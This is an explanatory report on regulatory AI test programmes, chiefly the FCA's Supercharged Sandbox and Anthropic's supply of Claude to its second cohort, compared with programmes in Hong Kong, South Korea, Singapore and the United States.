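# Frontier AI developers as model suppliers to regulators' test programmes

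## How regulators' AI test programmes work and who takes part

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator lets selected firms develop or test a product under set conditions, with support from its staff. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched a sandbox for financial technology in 2016. The EU, the United States, Japan, Estonia and Singapore have since announced or started sandboxes for AI, according to *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Some bodies use the term more narrowly. In the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for regulators, a sandbox typically involves a temporary waiver or other loosening of the rules. Many AI programmes called sandboxes don't loosen any rules.

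An AI product in such a programme often has more than one maker, because the firm that the regulator admits may build on another company's general-purpose model. For example, the American developer Anthropic has supplied its model Claude to the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox since July 2026, according to an FCA announcement that month.

### Why regulators test alongside firms

Many rules predate products that work without a person or change after sale. DSIT gives medical imaging as an example. UK radiation law sets out three accountable roles for medical scans, and only an identifiable, registered health professional can fill them. An AI tool may therefore flag an abnormality or draft a preliminary report, but it cannot lawfully report on a scan alone, however accurate it is. Laws on what may use British pavements and roads, some of which date from 1835, are an obstacle to delivery robots.

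The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) repeats the regulator's commitment to the Prime Minister to rely on its existing rules and write none specifically for AI. Those rules mostly set outcomes and leave the method open, so each firm has to work out how much evidence is enough. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) collects 67 responses on how this works in practice. Firms build a prototype, find that it has technical merit, and then go no further, a pattern known as "proof-of-concept paralysis". Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was sufficient or 95% was needed, and whether a system had to match a human or do clearly better. A few added that senior managers, whom UK rules make personally answerable for taking "reasonable steps", hesitate to approve AI for fear of repercussions.

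Only 15 of the 67 respondents were regulated firms. The others included consultancies, AI specialists and large technology providers, many of which stand to gain if banks adopt AI faster. Their answers are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how much each one matters.

The FCA's proposal includes questions the regulator itself needs to answer, including how to judge whether a model is robust, what follows for its use if nobody can explain its output, and how much bias a firm should remove. Towers (2026), writing in *AI Live Testing* as head of the FCA's data science unit, describes firms' reports of their difficulties as "material intelligence" on what is happening in the market. The FCA (2026) also promised a report on good and poor practice in financial AI before the end of the year.

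DSIT reports that the FCA's innovation services, which include its sandbox, cut time to market by 40% compared with standard authorisation. But these services choose which firms to admit, and that selection may explain some of the difference.

### Three kinds of programme

A development environment does not expose customers to the AI being tested. The regulator, usually with a technology company, gives participants a closed online workspace with computing power, software and synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones without describing an actual person. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* works this way and also provides mentors and a closing showcase. The report *Sandboxes for data* would class the workspace as an "operational" sandbox, in which people handle data, and would reserve "regulatory" for programmes of dialogue and guidance, though the FCA's programme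 has some of both.

Synthetic data contain only the patterns that their makers put in or copied from past records, so a system that does well on artificial fraud may do badly against criminals who have changed their methods. Respondents to the FCA said more generally that a model can behave very differently in use than in validation.

In live testing, the product serves real customers within agreed limits. The FCA's programme is called AI Live Testing. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* of January 2026, an applicant needs a mature prototype, some test results and a plan to launch within months. If the activity requires FCA authorisation, the firm should already hold it. FCA staff and the firm first discuss the system and its risks, then go through the firm's plan for testing and monitoring. The firm then runs the system in the market, and both sides assess the findings.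 The process takes about six months for each group of firms. The limits vary with the product. For a lender, the FCA's 2025 proposal suggests capping the volume of loans, adding human review and having a "stop button" procedure.

A firm can go through either kind of programme without any change in the law. With legal relief, the state suspends or adjusts a named rule for a named participant and a fixed period. In Utah's well-documented scheme, the state's AI office can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

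Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's briefing, shows how narrow such relief can be. One company, August AI, may use its software to authorise 30-, 60- or 90-day refills of existing, non-controlled medicines for stable adults, but not to start a prescription or change a dose. Licensed prescribers check refills before they reach the patient at first, and afterwards only in later phases. In return, the state's licensing division does not enforce certain pharmacy, medical, nursing and telehealth rules against the company, though all other rules still apply. In its agreement with Doctronic, another AI health company, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) kept in force every law it had not expressly waived and stated that the relief was not an endorsement.

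DSIT acknowledges that most UK sandboxes are advisory, meaning that the regulator gives guidance but the law stays the same. In June 2026 the government launched an advisory sandbox for legal services, announced in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a government guide for businesses, sets out a plan for cross-sector powers to modify or disapply legislation during a trial, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) gives 2027 as the year they will be ready. The FCA may already consider waiving or modifying requirements for a firm in live testing, which involves real customers.

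### Five roles

The regulator selects participants, sets the conditions and can end a test. It contributes staff time and guidance, and sometimes data or legal relief. In return it sees products, and the problems firms have with them, earlier than it would through ordinary supervision. The FCA has another reason to want a busy programme, which is its secondary objective to support the UK economy's growth and competitiveness.

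The participant is the firm that builds or runs the AI system. It brings the idea, does most of the work and remains responsible for obeying the law. The FCA also expects firms in live testing to share test documents and monitoring data. In return, participants get tools, advice and contacts. In the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox Showcase (January 2026) video Transcript* (2026), a delegate who had half expected the regulator to refuse such uses of AI welcomed the chance to experiment before spending much time and money. The film is promotional, but the benefit is plausible. The FCA states on its programme page that participants do not get approval, but the Royal Statistical Society warned the FCA that organisations may treat participation as approval anyway.

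The model provider develops a general-purpose model, offers it to others, and contributes access to it in a test programme. It presumably gains future business, since a firm that has built its prototype on one company's model is likely to consider that company first when it starts paying for a model. Association with a regulator may also help the provider with cautious customers elsewhere.

The host runs the computing platform that participants use. It manages accounts, stores the datasets and supplies the processing power. NayaOne hosts the FCA's platform, and the chipmaker NVIDIA contributes computing infrastructure and software. A host gains experience of working with a regulator and meets firms that may later want a similar platform.

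The technical assessor helps to judge whether a participant's tests measure the right things. In AI Live Testing, the FCA uses a British testing company, Advai, for this and gives it all the information that firms submit, so Advai gets a close view of how financial firms build AI. Utah brought outside evaluators into its health-care programme in October 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Not every programme has a technical assessor, and one organisation can hold several roles, as when a firm that trains its own model is both participant and model provider.

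### The model, the system and where the model runs

An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained network, plus its instructions, data, controls, human checks and setting. The FCA's AI Live Testing examines the system because the FCA thinks the risks and benefits of AI depend on the specific use. Towers writes that people often ask whether it examines foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on.

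There is a good case for this, because a model that summarises documents accurately can still do harm if a firm feeds it outdated records or lets its output freeze an account without review. But a firm may not be able to examine a model it has bought. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose how an algorithm works, its known biases or its margins of error. The firm must then account for decisions it cannot fully explain. Some said firms currently tend to rely on internal models for this reason.

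A firm's control over a model it buys depends largely on where the model runs. With access through an application programming interface (API), the model runs on computers controlled by the provider or its cloud partner. The participant's software sends a request over the internet, containing instructions and any data the task needs, and receives the model's reply. The participant never holds the model, and the provider can update, restrict or retire it. The contract between them governs what happens to the requests. Respondents to the FCA complained of large models that change continuously in ways users cannot see. Version pinning, which fixes a system to one dated version of a model, guards against this for as long as the provider keeps that version available.

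Anyone can download the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model. A participant or host can run a fixed copy on its own computers, so requests stay there and the model changes only when whoever runs it replaces it. They have to pay for the hardware and keep the copy secure. Having the weights does not make the model transparent, because they are a very long list of numbers and the developer may not have disclosed the training data. A fixed copy can also give different answers to the same question, because the software normally chooses each word partly at random.

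### An example: a fraud-detection assistant

Suppose a payments company joins a test programme to build a fraud-detection assistant. Fraud detection is one of the uses that participants are exploring in the Supercharged Sandbox. The company already has software that flags suspicious transfers. The assistant reviews each flagged transfer alongside the customer's recent payments, writes a short assessment and recommends releasing the money, holding it or calling the customer, and an employee makes the decision.

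The company could build the assistant using synthetic payments in a development environment, then try it on a limited share of real transfers in live testing. It would need legal relief only if a rule prohibited what it planned, for instance if it wanted the assistant to hold payments by itself and the law required a person to do so. The table shows who controls each part when the model runs over an API and when the host runs a fixed copy.

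| Part of the assistant | API access | Fixed copy on the host's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model and its version | Model provider; the participant can pin a version while it remains available | Participant and host |
| Computers that run the model | Model provider or its cloud partner | Host |
| Instructions, and the records sent with each transfer | Participant | Participant |
| Synthetic payments used in development | Regulator and host | Regulator and host |
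| Decision to hold or release a payment | Participant's employee | Participant's employee |
| Tests and pass marks | Participant, with advice from the regulator and technical assessor | Participant, with advice from the regulator and technical assessor |
| Admission to the programme and removal from it | Regulator | Regulator |

Only the top two rows differ, but they affect the others. If the provider updates an unpinned model during a live test, the new version might recommend holding far more transfers by older customers. The earlier test results would then no longer describe the assistant customers face, even though the company had changed nothing and its employees were still making the decisions.

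The example raises questions about data, dependence, evaluation and oversight. Each API request sends a customer's payment history to the provider's computers. Requests made in development use synthetic payments but still send the company's instructions and methods. The company may also come to depend on the provider, because after months of adjusting its instructions to one model, it would have to repeat much of that work, and the testing, to switch. Somebody has to decide whether the assistant catches enough fraud without blocking too many honest customers, and the participant, the provider and the regulator all have reasons to hope for a good result. The FCA supervises the payments company, can demand information from it and can remove it from the programme. Admitting a participant does not settle what the FCA can demand from the company that trained the model, which is a separate legal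 question.

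## Anthropic's supply of Claude to the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox

The FCA admits firms to the Supercharged Sandbox in cohorts. It named no supplier of a general-purpose model for the first cohort. The second cohort can use the sandbox until 31 December 2026 and also has access to Anthropic's Claude.

### The first cohort

The Supercharged Sandbox runs on a platform supplied by NayaOne. The FCA signed a contract with the company in July 2022 for a secure place where early-stage firms could experiment with data, according to the contract notice, *Provision of a Digital Test Environment* (2022). Finextra reported in 2023 that the FCA was making the platform, called the Digital Sandbox, permanent, with more than 200 sets of synthetic, public or anonymised data. In June 2025 the FCA announced the Supercharged Sandbox, a collaboration with NVIDIA to give firms more computing power and AI software.

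The first cohort began on 30 September 2025 and had access until 9 January 2026. The FCA received 132 applications and now says it selected 22 firms. An earlier FCA list has 23 firms, including Virgin Money and the Principality building society, so one may have withdrawn.

At least two of these firms worked with models of their own. Napier AI, which sells compliance software, planned to develop models that detect money laundering and to test them on synthetic data. It hoped they would outperform systems that apply fixed rules, according to FinTech Global's *Napier AI joins FCA Supercharged Sandbox* (2025). Aveni tested software for supervising AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It used its own small language models to check the main model's behaviour. Aveni (2026) reports that these separate assessors performed better than a model checking its own answers,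 but gives no error rates. Aveni also estimates that general-purpose models reach roughly 70% of the quality a UK regulator would accept. It doesn't explain the figure, and it sells the specialised models it recommends instead.

Before Anthropic joined the sandbox, the trade publication Risk.net introduced its article *How FCA could help tackle third-party risk in AI* by describing the sandbox as designed to "reduce reliance on vendors". That description fits a firm like Napier AI well enough, but would not fit a firm that used the sandbox to build a product on Claude.

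### Claude joins the second cohort

Applications for the second cohort opened on 5 May 2026 and closed on 1 June. The FCA received 199, which was 51% more than for the first cohort, and selected 21 organisations. It accepted about 11% of applicants, compared with 17% for that cohort. Its lists name 19 of the 21, among them the pensions company Scottish Widows, the debt charity Money Advice Trust and the payments company TrueLayer. One participant, Ubyx, is working with Amazon.

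The cohort started on 13 July. On 22 July the FCA announced that Anthropic would give participants access to Claude, including Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Claude Code is a programming agent that writes, runs and corrects software on a developer's instructions. Claude Cowork does similar multi-step work on documents and files for people who don't program. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, intelligence and information officer, linked the supply to the regulator's commitment to economic growth.

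Applications had closed seven weeks before the announcement, so the announcement cannot have caused the rise in applications. Aveni's account, published while applications were open, mentions NVIDIA and NayaOne but not Anthropic. Firms probably applied without knowing that they would get Claude.

The FCA says the access is meant to speed up participants' development work. By that description, Claude is a tool for building products and need not be part of them. A firm could use Claude Code to write a fraud detector that contains no language model, and the detector would keep working after the firm lost access to Claude, whereas a customer assistant that sends each question to Claude would stop working.

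The FCA does not say on its pages whether participants may build Claude into their prototypes or only use it as a development tool, and "access to Claude" could cover both uses. If Claude is only a development tool, Anthropic's computers receive mainly code, documents and whatever data the developers give it. If it is built into a prototype, they also receive the records the prototype processes, and the prototype's test results depend partly on how well Claude performs.

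### What participants say they are building

The FCA describes the second cohort's projects only by theme. The themes include safer payments by AI agents, detection of fraud and economic crime, AI governance, access to financial services for vulnerable people, and compliance automation. Two participants have published more detail.

TrueLayer moves money directly from a shopper's bank account to a merchant, without a card. *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments*, by its communications director, Russell (2026), reports that the company will test how AI agents can start and complete such payments securely for consumers. When it joined, TrueLayer already had a working prototype that lets a shopper pay inside an AI shopping agent while a person stays involved in the transaction. The prototype covers a single immediate payment and a standing permission for future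 purchases. The standing permission looks harder to make safe, because the agent could presumably pay later without asking each time. TrueLayer would then need evidence that the agent stays within what the customer agreed to.

The Irish company calQrisk sells software for managing governance, risk and compliance to almost 300 organisations. Its press release, published by Shannon Chamber as *Irish RegTech company calQrisk selected by the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), describes AI that would give senior decision-makers continuous assurance about how their firm is meeting its obligations. Chris Hanlon, the chief executive, argues in FinTech Global's *calQrisk to develop AI oversight tools in FCA sandbox* that regulated organisations already hold the information they need but rarely connect it. The product would therefore draw together a firm's existing records. A useful test would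 check whether it misses or misstates anything a careful compliance officer would find.

Both companies issued press releases on the day of the FCA's announcement, and neither release mentions Claude. The releases are evidence of what the companies want to build, but not of which model they use.

Hanlon also said that selection by the FCA "validates both our vision and the investment" calQrisk had made. The FCA's programme page states that participation "does not indicate FCA approval, endorsement, or authorisation of a product or service". The FCA chose calQrisk's proposal over most of the others it received, which is some recognition of the idea, but it based that choice on an application, before calQrisk had built anything in the sandbox.

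The disclaimer concerns participation, and the participants on the programme page are the admitted firms. The page has no equivalent disclaimer for the products of Anthropic or the other suppliers, and the 22 July announcement has no disclaimer.

### From application to showcase

Firms apply through an online form. The FCA assesses whether the project is relevant to financial services, differs from what is already on the market and gives AI a substantive role. It also considers whether the firm can complete its testing plan in the time available, who would benefit, and why the firm needs this sandbox rather than more general help. The firm must have the data it needs or be able to get it, from the platform if necessary. The published criteria do not cover whose model the firm plans to use or whether it could switch to another.

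The FCA's participation pack for the first cohort gives the fullest description of the next stages. Each firm received a project space on the platform, with virtual computers that use graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. The datasets covered subjects such as fraud, consumer behaviour and digital identity. The FCA assigned each firm a staff coordinator and industry mentors, and opened the programme with an online training event.

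The FCA's pages do not explain how participants in the second cohort reach Claude. NayaOne might offer it inside the closed workspace, or participants might use separate accounts with Anthropic. Separate accounts could make it easier for a firm to work with Claude outside the environment that the FCA and NayaOne control.

During the building stage, firms in the first cohort had to record their milestones and results in the project space and tell their coordinator about problems early. At the end they submitted a testing report and a short video of the product in action. The FCA therefore received a record of each project, written by the participant.

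The FCA may also be able to watch participants' tests directly. Finextra described an "observation deck" on the Digital Sandbox that let regulators and others follow tests at a technical level. The FCA does not say on its pages whether the Supercharged Sandbox uses the deck, or whether the deck would show what participants send to Claude.

Twenty firms from the first cohort presented their work on 28 and 29 January 2026, according to NayaOne's *Inside the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026). They had used realistic but non-sensitive data and had no contact with live systems. Several teams changed their designs, narrowed their projects or made their AI agents less risky after testing exposed problems. That would be a useful result, since a firm can correct a design more easily before customers depend on it. But NayaOne does not identify the teams or give any measurements, and its account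 is partly an advertisement for its own platform.

The second cohort's showcase took place on 25 and 26 November 2026 at the FCA's head office in London. Neither the FCA nor the trade press appears to have published an account by early December. Participants still had five weeks of access left, so some of what they presented was probably unfinished. First-cohort firms, by contrast, presented almost three weeks after their access ended.

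That October the FCA published its promised examples of good practice in financial AI, too early to include anything from the showcase. On 18 November it launched the AI Spotlight Observatory, an online catalogue of AI uses from more than 200 organisations, which NayaOne designed and developed. The launch announcement names Anthropic, NVIDIA and NayaOne as supporters of the sandbox but gives no results from it.

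### What each supplier contributes and on what terms

| Supplier | Contribution | Terms in the FCA's published documents |
|---|---|---|
| NayaOne | The platform and participants' workspaces | Price, length of contract and method of selection |
| NVIDIA | Computing infrastructure, and software for preparing data and for building and adjusting models | Described as a collaboration, with no price |
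| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud computing for the first cohort, according to NayaOne | The FCA's descriptions of the programme do not list AWS as a supplier |
| Anthropic | Claude, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | Described as a collaboration, with no price |

There is much more public information about NayaOne than about the others. The FCA chose the company through an open procedure, in which any supplier may bid, and received three tenders, all from small or medium-sized companies. Cost counted for 40% of the score and quality for 60%, including a "regulator dashboard" and a data marketplace. The contract cost £1,023,660 before VAT for three years, with two optional one-year extensions at £323,200 each. Its initial term ended around July 2025, so the Supercharged Sandbox presumably runs on the extensions, which could last until mid-2027.

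Financial Planning Today reported that the FCA had "signed a deal" with Anthropic. The FCA describes Anthropic's "support" and a "collaboration", and does not mention a contract. The two accounts are compatible, since companies also sign agreements for things they give away, so "signed a deal" is weak evidence that the FCA is paying.

The FCA's programme page and announcements leave the following open:

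- whether Anthropic provides Claude free, at a discount or at full price, who pays if anyone does, and how much each participant may use
- which versions of Claude participants get, and whether they can fix a prototype to one of them
- what Anthropic may do with the instructions, code and data that participants send, and how long it may keep them
- how the FCA came to choose Anthropic, including which side made the first approach
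- whether the FCA asked other developers, or would accept a similar offer from one of them
- whether participants can keep their Claude accounts and stored work after 31 December.

Some of the answers may exist elsewhere, for example in a contract notice, a statement by Anthropic or a reply to a freedom-of-information request. The FCA may have held no competition because it was not buying anything. Free access would be a benefit in kind to the FCA or the participants.

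The missing version numbers make the test results harder to rely on. A participant that began in July and presented in November might have tested its prototype on two versions of Claude without separating the results. Participants could prevent this by recording the version used in each test, but the FCA's published guidance for the programme does not mention doing this.

Anthropic's standard terms might cover the code and instructions that participants send, or the FCA might have negotiated special terms for the cohort.

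## How financial regulators elsewhere bring models into their programmes

Regulators in Hong Kong, South Korea and Singapore also help financial firms build on general-purpose models. None of them seems to have brought in one developer to supply a whole cohort, as the FCA did with Anthropic. Hong Kong's regulators provide the computers, and each institution finds its own model. South Korea's regulator suspends a security rule that would otherwise stop financial firms from using outside models. Singapore's central bank has mostly worked with banks and technology companies on shared guidance. The United States had no programme when officials encouraged large banks to test a new Anthropic model in April 2026, and Anthropic decided who could use the model.

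These arrangements differ in who supplies the model, where it runs, who evaluates the results and what the regulator receives.

### Hong Kong: free computing for models the banks choose

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises the territory's banks. It runs the GenA.I. Sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park that has an AI supercomputing centre. For the first cohort, announced in December 2024, the HKMA chose 15 projects from more than 40 proposals. Ten banks and four technology partners took part, according to the HKMA's report on the results, *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025). The HKMA (2025) announced that a second cohort of 20 banks was due to start trials in early 2026.

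In March 2026 the HKMA and the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions launched a successor, Sandbox++, which other financial firms could join. The pensions regulator, the MPFA (2026), told firms in a circular that participants would get free use of GPUs at Cyberport and feedback from supervisors. In August the four regulators, advised by four academics, chose the first cohort from nearly 100 proposals. The cohort covers 36 use cases, 30 institutions and 27 technology partners, with a focus on AI agents that handle whole processes such as payments or insurance claims, according to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*.

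The Insurance Authority's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox++* sets out the terms of Hong Kong's sandbox. Only a regulated institution can apply, and it may work with any technology company or none. Cyberport keeps a catalogue of providers, including developers of language models, for institutions that want help finding a partner. Applicants must describe the models they plan to use, which is not a requirement in the FCA's published criteria for the Supercharged Sandbox. Participation is free, but each institution pays for its own staff and any deal with a partner. A model provider therefore supplies the institution, and the regulators do not need to accept anything from the provider.

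Some of the partners are large developers. The MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* includes Google, IBM, Tencent Cloud and two ByteDance businesses, Volcano Engine and BytePlus. It does not match partners to institutions or identify any models. Google, for example, offers both open-weight and closed models, so a partner's name is a poor guide to the model. Some institutions, such as WeChat Pay Hong Kong, belong to the same group as a listed partner, in this case Tencent Cloud.

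#### Which models the first cohort used

The only model the HKMA names in its report on the first cohort is Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba, whose cloud business was one of the four technology partners. An unnamed bank used it to draft reports of suspicious transactions. The HKMA identifies the models in other experiments only by size, from 3 billion parameters upwards.

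Most of these models were probably open-weight, because the banks spent much of their time fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. They did this on Cyberport's machines, which required the weights. The HKMA warns that closed models, which firms often reach through an API, allow less customisation and come with less information about updates, but it does not identify a trial that used one.

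The banks' main technical finding also concerned fine-tuning. Small models that they had trained for one task could match or beat larger general ones. In the HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025), an official described this as the power of a "Specialised Major" over "General Studies". Participants are well placed to discover this when a programme gives them free GPUs. Those who receive a general model over an API are less likely to test small fine-tuned models, so the form of supply probably affects what a regulator learns about which models suit finance.

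#### Who measured the results

The banks tested their own systems and the HKMA compiled what they reported. In the experiment with Qwen3-32B, for example, the unmodified model wrote reports too poor to be worth scoring. With better instructions and a few examples, the reports improved but still scored below 0.02 on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely the wording of a generated text matches one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 annotated samples, and both scores rose above 0.86.

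The gain is large, but the two measures mostly capture similarity of wording. A correct report in different words would score badly, while one in the house style could score well even if it named the wrong account. A score of 0.86 is very high for free text, so the bank's reports may follow a fairly fixed template. Banks in the cohort typically held back about a tenth of their data for a final test, but the HKMA does not give the number of reports behind these scores. It concluded that the model was a viable aid to investigators, but confirming that would require knowing how often the model got the facts of a case wrong.

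Another bank trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find investment opportunities in financial news, using training examples whose reasoning was written by a larger model. A large model judged the results and preferred the final version to the previous one on about 70% of 500 test articles. The bank also measured how often the small model's analysis agreed with a large model's. Such agreement is good evidence that the small model had learned to imitate a large one, but much weaker evidence that either model interpreted the news correctly.

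The business results come from the banks as well. They reported preparing suspicious transaction reports in 30% to 80% less time, and processing a memo in about five minutes instead of a day. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably. The HKMA does not say which bank reported which figure, or how many people or documents the figures cover. Self-reported figures cannot support its statement that the sandbox "conclusively demonstrated" the technology's potential in banking.

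Nine of the ten banks also published fact sheets, which the HKMA notes do not necessarily represent its views. Citibank's fact sheet is on the website of Aereve, a technology partner, so a supplier helped publish at least one account of a trial.

Each institution in Sandbox++ must update its regulator when asked and submit a final report on the outcomes and lessons. The programme generally lasts six to eight months from selection, so the first final reports should reach the regulators between late February and late April 2027, barring extensions. The published terms don't require an outside evaluator or a copy of the tested model, so the regulator depends on the participant's own account, as in the FCA's sandbox.

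The HKMA itself worked with Amazon Web Services to develop a chatbot that answers questions about the lessons of the sandbox, as it announced when the first cohort ended (HKMA, 2025). In the announcement, the HKMA did not say who paid for the chatbot or which model it uses.

### South Korea: exemptions from network separation

South Korean financial firms have had to keep their networks separate from the internet since September 2013, a rule meant to stop hackers, according to The Korea Times (2024). The rule made most generative AI unusable in finance because firms reach it over the internet.

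In August 2024 the regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), set out a plan to loosen the rule. It would exempt firms through its regulatory sandbox if they first prepared adequate security measures (FSC, 2024). The Financial Supervisory Service, which examines financial firms, and the Financial Security Institute, the sector's cybersecurity organisation, inspect and advise applicants. The exemption gives legal relief for services that real customers will use, but the FSC does not provide a model or a place to build one.

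The FSC also planned to widen access to data in stages. It began with pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers, and would consider letting firms process full personal credit information later, with further safeguards.

Firms submitted 141 applications to the FSC for generative AI services. In December 2024 it designated the first of them, including conversational services for currency exchange and asset management and a tool that analyses insurance coverage (The Asia Business Daily, *Financial Services Commission Designates First Innovative Service Based on Generative AI*). The chairman, Kim Byung-hwan, took the number of applications as a sign of strong demand for reform. The number also shows how many firms had plans that depended on an outside provider.

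A designation covers a particular service, and at first it was also tied to a particular model, so a firm that wanted to replace its model had to go through designation again. In April 2026 the FSC dropped this requirement for simple changes with low security risk, which now need only written confirmation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated*. Developers release new models so often that the old procedure must have left firms running outdated ones. But the new test is about security, and a replacement model can be as secure as the old one and still give worse insurance advice. The firm will presumably have to find that out for itself.

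That month the FSC also removed some cloud software for administrative and back-office work from the sandbox, as described in The Accountant's *South Korea's FSC eases financial SaaS network rules*. The sandbox has therefore served partly as an interim step before a wider change in the rule.

### Singapore: shared guidance first, tests later

In mid-2023 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched Project MindForge to improve how financial firms manage the risks of AI. The first consortium consisted of MAS, six banks, the banks' association, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture, according to *MAS Project MindForge*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann. The consortium produced a risk framework and a "platform-agnostic" reference architecture, a general plan of the components a firm needs, not tied to any one supplier's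 technology.

The second phase added insurers and asset managers. It ended in March 2026 with a risk-management toolkit developed by 24 firms, according to an MAS release republished by Mondo Visione. The work continues under MAS's BuildFin.ai initiative, whose members include technology providers and research institutes.

The technology companies in MindForge contributed expertise, and MAS received guidance that the whole sector could use. MindForge did not give participants a common model or a platform for running one. Google and Microsoft also sell AI services to banks, so they had an interest in how the framework divided responsibility between suppliers and customers.

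MAS has since settled much of that division itself. Under guidelines it issued on 7 October 2026, financial firms remain accountable for AI in their services even if another company developed or operates it. Firms should consider how transparent and explainable a third party's AI is before using it, and plan for unexpected behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. If a firm cannot reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

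In November 2026 Singapore announced that it would invite AI companies to build and test tools for lending to small businesses, using realistic synthetic data, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime*. Technology companies would run these trials themselves, whereas in Hong Kong they can join only through a regulated institution. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also plans a sandbox with the Future of Finance Institute in which AI agents manage companies' cash and make payments. Companies would set each agent's mandate and banks would decide which instructions to accept, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. MAS does not seem to have announced whose models either programme will use.

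MAS and the FCA have also agreed to test AI products jointly, according to Rajah & Tann. A firm taking part in both countries would need a model it could use in both.

### Access to Mythos in the United States and South Korea

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave access only to a small group of organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, Amazon and Apple, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had met executives of the largest US banks at short notice and encouraged them to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI*, which relays Bloomberg's report, adds that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup,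 Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were reportedly testing the model too.

The officials had no sandbox through which to give banks access, so a bank that wanted to follow their advice needed Anthropic's consent, and the company had its own reasons for keeping the group small. Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with US officials before releasing it, but nothing in the reporting suggests that they chose the banks, set conditions for the tests or required the banks to share their findings. Banks have good reason to keep those findings private, since they would list weaknesses in the banks' own defences, though supervisors may ask for them in the ordinary course of supervision.

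South Korea responded to the same model with a formal procedure. The FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026), published in May, offers temporary relief from the separation rule to firms that want to use advanced AI for cybersecurity. The 49 eligible firms each have at least 10 trillion won in assets and at least 1,000 staff. Experts first assess an applicant's security and AI skills. The FSC then issues a no-action letter, a written promise not to enforce the rule. The letter lasts one year and covers only defensive security work. The FSC planned to screen applicants in three rounds before the end of 2026, starting with about ten firms.

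After testing, firms must report to the government on the threats that advanced models pose, how attackers might use them and what defends against them. The FSC will use the reports to write guidelines for the whole sector. This requirement is more specific than Hong Kong's for a final report, which should make the firms' reports easier to compare. The Financial Security Institute offered to help check for vulnerabilities at up to 17 firms that did not apply, so someone other than the firm and the model supplier would take part in the testing.

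The relief removes only the Korean obstacle, so a firm that wanted to use Mythos itself would still have needed Anthropic's agreement, as a US bank did. The FSC is also considering using the sandbox to exempt the firms with the strongest security completely from network separation.

### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who supplies the model | Where it runs | Who evaluates | What the regulator receives |
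|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: FCA's Supercharged Sandbox | Anthropic supplies Claude to the second cohort; some firms in the first used their own models | Claude presumably runs on computers of Anthropic or a cloud partner | Participant | Testing report and video, under the first cohort's rules |
| Hong Kong: GenA.I. Sandbox and Sandbox++ | Each institution chooses; Qwen3-32B is the only model named in the HKMA's report | Cyberport's supercomputing centre | Institution | Application that describes the models, updates on request, final report |
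| South Korea: exemption for generative AI services | Outside provider that the firm chooses | Usually the provider's cloud | Two official bodies inspect security; the firm presumably tests quality | Application and evidence of security measures |
| South Korea: one-year relief for security work | Outside provider, if it agrees | Usually the provider's cloud | Experts screen the firm, which then runs the tests | Findings on threats and defences |
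| Singapore: Project MindForge | No common model | No common platform | Consortium members develop guidance | Risk framework and toolkit |
| United States: banks' tests of Mythos | Anthropic, to organisations it selects | Presumably computers of Anthropic or a cloud partner | Each bank | No known reporting duty |

In the programmes that involve testing, the regulated firm does most of it. The programmes differ more in who runs the computers. In Hong Kong the regulators' partner runs them, while some others rely on a provider's cloud.

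### What hosting a fixed copy gains and costs

If a Hong Kong bank keeps the exact weights, instructions and test data, its regulator could ask it a year later to repeat the test on the same model. A bank that uses the model through an API can repeat it only if the provider still offers that version.

Hosting also gives a bank more freedom to adapt the model and choose its size. One bank in Hong Kong found that a model with 14 billion parameters answered in about half the time of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, with around 80% of its performance. The smaller model may suit a busy customer service desk. Another bank tried a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it adjusts only a small part of the model, and lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with full fine-tuning.

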